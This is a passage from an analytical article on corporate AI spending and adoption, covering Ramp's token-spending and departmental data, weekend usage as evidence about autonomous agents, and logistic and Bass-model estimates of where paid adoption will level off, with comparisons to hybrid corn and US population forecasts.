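| Lisk, from a demand model for single products | 0.78 |

Only Lisk tried to separate the effect of price from everything else that was changing. Lisk's figure is also the lowest in the table, as one would expect if the others include growth that would have happened anyway.

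Tunguz cites Anthropic as a counterexample to the pessimists. Its revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly growth had jumped from 48% to 132% after its Opus 4.5 model reduced the cost of a typical task in November 2025. This shows that sales can grow rapidly when costs fall sharply. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the lower cost. The half-year also ended in June, before the slowdown that Glyman described.

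OpenAI said that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled between July and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief had put the growth from June to July at 32%. If both statements use the same measure, business revenue grew by roughly another 50% in August and September, when Ramp recorded almost no growth in token spending.

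Gains at competitors' expense could explain part of the difference, and Ramp's coverage is another likely reason. Tunguz points out that corporate cards miss deals made directly with large companies and purchases through cloud providers' marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half of its sales. Ramp also sees invoices, but a firm that buys Claude through its Amazon account may appear in Ramp's data as an Amazon customer. The autumn standstill was therefore probably real for the startups and technology firms that dominate the spending data, but a weak guide to what the largest corporations were doing.

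Demand for computing can grow even when spending on tokens is flat. If a vendor halves its price by accepting a smaller profit and its customers double their use, spending stays the same but the vendor needs more chips to serve them. If it halves the price because the model has become twice as efficient, it may need no more chips than before. Tunguz reported that rents for the specialized chips that run AI rose 48% over the year to November 2026, which suggests that computing was still scarce. In October, Kharazian and the investor Gavin Baker argued publicly over what falling spending on models would mean for companies that had bet on AI infrastructure.

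Changes in token spending affect Anthropic more than most AI companies. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use rather than flat subscriptions, so lower token prices immediately reduce its revenue unless customers use more tokens.

### Engineers, support desks and weekends

In November 2026, Ramp began to divide AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October, though the amount they spent was below its summer high. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

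That would be a large shift in four months, and it suggests that AI is spreading beyond programming. The share of all other departments fell from 99.2% to 86.7%, so their combined spending shrank unless the total rose by more than 14%. Because so much of the money comes from 1% of firms, a few companies launching customer service chatbots could have produced much of the rise. Kharazian also expects support teams to rely on cheaper, faster models. If they do, they could use a great many tokens without replacing the revenue that engineers once added.

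Ramp next looked for signs that AI agents were working without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, published on 1 December, Kharazian and Ryan Stevens (2026) reasoned that agents working around the clock would use tokens evenly over the week, which would give Sunday 14.3% of the total. Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

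Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% to 6.3%. Sunday use would have fallen only if the weekly total had grown by less than 56% over the same period. The total almost certainly grew by much more, so Sunday use rose too, but more slowly than weekday use.

Any estimate of autonomous work from these figures depends on how much people use AI on Sundays. Let *a* be the share of tokens that agents use evenly throughout the week, and *h* the share of the remaining tokens that are used on Sundays. Sunday's share of the total is then *a*/7 + (1 − *a*)*h*. If *h* is 6.5%, as for card transactions, the figures imply no round-the-clock agent use. But card transactions include restaurant meals, hotels and automatic renewals, which continue at weekends. If people do only 3% of their AI work on Sundays, *a* is about 29%. The note's argument therefore depends mostly on its comparison with card spending,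 which may be the wrong comparison.

A reader of the note made a different objection in the comments, which was that the weekly pattern shows when work arrives but not whether people or agents do it. Customers send most of their support requests on weekdays, so an agent that answered all of them without human help would still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The same is true of agents that check invoices or review new code.

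OpenRouter's data give a very different impression of how common agents are. Freedom Bunker reported that by August 2026, agents used an average of 7.3 trillion tokens a day, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, so the totals overstate how much new work they did. The two sources can both be right, because an agent that a programmer starts at work and checks a few hours later uses its tokens on a weekday.

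Data from Anthropic also suggest that use of coding tools follows the working week. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, requests about server design, debugging and data storage fell the most at weekends, while requests about gaming, financial trading and the design of AI agents rose the most (Anthropic, 2026). People seem to switch from work to their own projects at weekends.

Ramp's weekend figures are good evidence that most companies do not yet run software factories day and night. They are weaker evidence on whether agents could do so, because cost also limits what firms allow. Kharazian told IT Brew that Ramp bars its own employees from using the most advanced models for certain tasks that run overnight in a loop, such as preparing a daily news briefing.

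## Whether the curve is near its ceiling

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In Ramp's October 2026 letter, Kharazian wrote that paid adoption felt as if it was "at the top of the S-curve", so growth would have to come from customers using AI more. In June, however, Ramp had described the share of businesses using AI as fast approaching 100%.

Paid adoption was 55.9% in September, so both remarks can be right only if one is about paying for AI and the other is about using it. Suppose 95 of 100 firms use AI, 57 of them pay for it, and the other 38 use free chatbots, personal accounts or features bundled with their office software. Use would then be close to its limit, and paid adoption may be too if those 38 firms never want anything better.

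But those 38 firms are also the easiest customers to win, because they already use the product. The example's 95% is also a guess. Ramp gave no figure for use when it made the June remark, and the Census Bureau's survey found that only about a quarter of American firms used AI that autumn. Use is surely more common among Ramp's customers, but nobody has published a measurement.

### Corn, televisions and the logistic curve

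The classic study of an S-curve in a new technology is about corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which yielded some 15% to 20% more than the older varieties. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches summarized the growth in each area with a formula that the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had named the "logistic" in 1845, according to Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*:

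*y* = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *y* is the share of adopters at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The speed of the approach depends on *b*. Changing *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later without altering its shape.

The share grows at a rate of *by*(1 − *y*/*K*). Growth is slow at first because *y* is small, fastest when *y* is half of *K*, and slow at the end because *y* is close to *K*. An adoption rate of 56% is therefore near the top of the curve if the ceiling is 60%, but just past the steepest point if the ceiling is 100%.

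Griliches fitted separate curves for 31 states and found very different ceilings, such as 100% in Iowa and Illinois, 65% in North Dakota and 53% in Louisiana. Profit was the main explanation. Two measures of it, average corn acreage per farm and the yield before hybrids arrived, accounted for about 71% of the variation among states. A farmer who grew a little corn on poor land to feed a few animals had no use for a bigger harvest.

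Something similar may be true of AI. A small restaurant that writes few documents could know exactly what a chatbot does and still have no reason to pay for one. If so, adoption among restaurants would level off well below adoption among software companies, and the gap would persist.

Different ceilings also make the overall rate harder to interpret. Griliches noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, although the approximation works if the parts develop in similar ways. Ramp's sectors range from about 80% in information to 33% in accommodation and food, so a single curve is at best a rough summary.

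#### Why growth speeds up

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) offers an explanation for the S shape, using a model that assumes the timing of a customer's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of color televisions.

*The Bass Model*, a marketing text, gives the chance that a remaining customer buys now as *m* + *wF*. The term *m* is constant, and *wF* grows with the number of existing buyers, where *w* is the strength of word of mouth and *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought.

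Suppose 600 firms will eventually buy, *m* is 1% a month and *w* is 5%. In the first month, about 6 firms buy. When half of them have bought, each of the remaining 300 has a 3.5% chance of buying in a given month, so about 10 or 11 do. When 90% have bought, the chance has risen to 5.5%, but only 60 firms remain, so about 3 buy. If *m* is zero, the model becomes the logistic model.

Bass modeled first purchases, and a first purchase can't be undone. The model therefore suits JPMorganChase's count of firms that have ever paid for AI better than it suits Ramp's rate, which falls when firms cancel.

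### Estimating the ceiling from three readings

Anyone who believes that adoption follows a logistic curve can estimate its ceiling from three readings equally far apart in time. Let *z* = 1/*y*. The formula then becomes

*z* = 1/*K* + (1/*K*) exp(−(*a* + *bt*))

The last term shrinks by the same factor over each equal interval. The three values of *z* − 1/*K* therefore form a geometric sequence, in which the square of the middle value equals the product of the outer two:

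(*z*₂ − 1/*K*)² = (*z*₁ − 1/*K*)(*z*₃ − 1/*K*)

When both sides are multiplied out, the 1/*K*² terms cancel, leaving

*K* = (*z*₁ + *z*₃ − 2*z*₂) / (*z*₁*z*₃ − *z*₂²)

Ramp's adoption rates for March, July and November 2025 were 35%, 43.3% and 45%. With the rates written as decimals, their reciprocals are 2.857, 2.309 and 2.222. The formula's numerator is then 0.460 and its denominator 1.016, which gives a ceiling of about 45%. An analyst who did this calculation in early December 2025, when Ramp reported a flat November, would have concluded that adoption had reached its ceiling, but the December rate was 46.6%.

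| Months used | Rates | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| March, July and November 2025 | 35%, 43.3%, 45% | 45% |
| March 2025, September 2025, March 2026 | 35%, 43.8%, 50.4% | 60% |
| September 2025, March 2026, September 2026 | 43.8%, 50.4%, 55.9% | 70% |
| October 2025, April 2026, October 2026 | 44.8%, 50.6%, 56.8% | 166% |

The curve with a 60% ceiling is already too low, though adoption hasn't yet passed 60%. It gives 55.2% for October 2026, but Ramp reported 56.8%. The ceiling estimate in the last row is impossible, because no more than 100% of firms can pay for AI, though it uses readings from just one month later than the row above. On a logistic curve, percentage growth must slow steadily as adoption approaches the ceiling. Between the October and April readings used in the last row, it barely slowed, from 12.9% in the first half-year to 12.3% in the second. The formula can fit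 that only with a very high ceiling.

#### How little separates 70% from 100%

These estimates mix figures from different releases of Ramp's data, and a small revision can change the result a lot. The readings for November 2025, March 2026 and July 2026 give a ceiling of 93% with the July rate that Ramp first published, 55.7%, but 67% with the revised rate of about 54.8%.

The 70% estimate has a better basis than most, because both September rates come from Ramp's current data and only the March rate comes from an older version. But an error of 0.6 points in the March rate would be enough to raise the estimated ceiling from 70% to 100%. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that passes through the same two September rates puts March 2026 at 49.8% instead of 50.4%.

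To match the year's growth, the 70% curve must approach its ceiling faster, with *b* at about 0.85 a year, than the 100% curve, with *b* at about 0.49. Both values are close to those for hybrid corn, for which *b* was 0.79 in Illinois and 0.51 in Alabama. For October 2026 the two curves give 56.7% and 56.9%, on either side of the adoption rate Ramp reported. They diverge slowly, reaching about 63% and 67% by September 2027, so another year of data on a single vintage might begin to distinguish them.

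More data and better methods help less than one might expect. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that when researchers fit the Bass model to unfinished growth, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the last observation and rises as more observations come in. Across twelve innovations, a 10% increase in the number of adopters went with an increase of about 5% in estimated market size.

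The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model can't fully explain it. The data contain too little information about the ceiling until growth is well advanced. In realistic marketing conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. Making the model more flexible made the drift worse.

Ramp's figures show a similar pattern, but with larger swings. From November 2025 to March 2026, the adoption rate rose by 12% in relative terms and the estimated ceiling by 33%. From March to September 2026, the adoption rate rose by 11% and the estimated ceiling by 17%.

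### Ceilings that moved

A curve can fit a century of data closely and still have the wrong ceiling. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published a logistic curve for the population of the United States. It passes exactly through the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and applying the three-point formula to those counts reproduces its ceiling of 197.27 million people. The curve gave 122.4 million for 1930, and the census counted 122.8 million.

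After the 1940 census count fell almost five million short of the curve, *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) fitted a new one with a ceiling of 184 million. Both curves matched the 16 counts very well. The U.S. population passed both ceilings in the 1960s, growing from 179.3 million in 1960 to 203.2 million in 1970. *U.S. Population Data* fits a version of the logistic to the counts through 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million.

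Pearl and colleagues warned that a population would stay on its curve only if the conditions of its growth did not change seriously. That condition is hard to meet for AI, since the models and their prices change every few months.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) similarly describes the ceiling for hybrid corn as "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or better markets for corn would change it. In 1959 the South was still moving toward roughly 70% to 80% adoption, although the curves from 1957 had put Mississippi's ceiling at 60% and Louisiana's at 53%. (The range describes the whole region, so those two states may have remained below it.) A constant ceiling fitted well in most of the country, but Griliches had a big advantage over anyone studying AI in 2026, because many areas had almost completely switched to hybrid corn and the curves covered most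 of the climb, from 5% to 95% of the ceiling.

Four decades later, in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption grows simply because time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried an alternative in which farmers responded to the rising quality and falling price of hybrids.

That alternative is a better way to think about Ramp's rate, but quality and price don't affect every firm equally. A lower price per token matters to a software company with a large API bill, but much less to a builder deciding whether to buy a first chatbot subscription, because the builder will never see a token price. A product that can reliably prepare an estimate or follow up on an unpaid invoice would matter more to that builder.

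Improvements can also lower the ceiling for paid adoption. If free chatbots and the assistants bundled with office software become good enough for most small firms, more firms will use AI and fewer will need to pay for it separately. Both of Kharazian's remarks would then come true.

### The information sector at 80%

The best evidence that paid adoption is nearing a ceiling comes from the information sector, where adoption is highest. Ramp's rate for the sector was flat at about 80% in September 2026. Software and media companies have every opportunity to learn about AI, so if a fifth of them still don't pay for it, other industries may well level off at a lower rate.

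However, adoption in this sector has risen after a flat month before. According to Ramp, adoption among technology firms was flat at 72% in August 2025 and reached 74% by October. It slipped in November, but adoption in the information sector was about 80% the following summer. Ramp's "technology" and "information" groups may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole six-point increase from October.

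The remaining fifth may also include firms that pay for AI in ways Ramp misses, such as with another bank's card. So 80% could be close to the highest rate Ramp can measure, even in a sector where nearly every firm pays for AI.

Even if 80% is a firm ceiling for the information sector, the overall rate is not necessarily near its own ceiling. If every sector eventually reached 80%, the overall rate would rise another 23 points from October's 56.8%. In April 2026, Kharazian gave some reason to expect such a rise, writing for Ramp that the broader market does what early adopters do "a few months later". That remark was about the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI, and firms that copy their peers' choice of vendor won't necessarily copy the decision to buy. Still, it is somewhat at odds with the October remark, because if other firms follow the leaders into buying AI, the market is far from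 the top of its curve.

The history of hybrid corn suggests that they may not follow all the way. The ceiling on its adoption varied with how much farmers stood to gain, and the gains from AI probably vary as much. But venture-backed construction firms on Ramp pay for AI nearly as often as information firms do, so the nature of building work doesn't rule out an adoption rate near 80%. These firms may be unusual, though. They may sell software to other builders, for example, in which case their adoption would be weak evidence about an ordinary roofing contractor.

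Slow growth is not a sign of a low ceiling either. Hybrid corn spread more slowly in New York than in almost any other state (*b* was only 0.36), but its estimated ceiling there was 95%. In Mississippi, where it spread at the same rate, the estimated ceiling was 60%.

### Personal computers and the internet

Comparisons with earlier technologies are usually about how fast people adopted them. Stanford HAI reported that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

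That figure counts people, including those who use free tools at home, so it can't be compared with the share of firms paying for AI in Ramp's data. Generative AI also started fast partly because earlier technologies had already spread. A household that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, while most people who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had a device and an internet connection.

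It also bears mainly on *b*, not on *K*. A technology can spread quickly among the people who find it useful and then stop, or spread slowly and still reach nearly everyone. In Griliches' data, speed and ceiling were often high together because profit drove both, but the connection could be loose, as in New York.

Computer adoption is more useful as a warning that a pause can be temporary. The Economist recalled that it slowed in the late 1980s, and a three-point estimate made then would probably have put the ceiling far below the eventual level. By the mid-1990s, families could use a computer to get on the internet, which had hardly been a reason to buy one ten years earlier.

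Griliches found that the number of farm tractors grew so steadily that only the deep depression years of 1932 to 1934 visibly disturbed the trend. But those figures were annual, so they would not show a pause of two or three months. Annual figures for Ramp's rate would show a rise from about 35% in March 2025 to 50.4% in March 2026, but not the three stalls in between.
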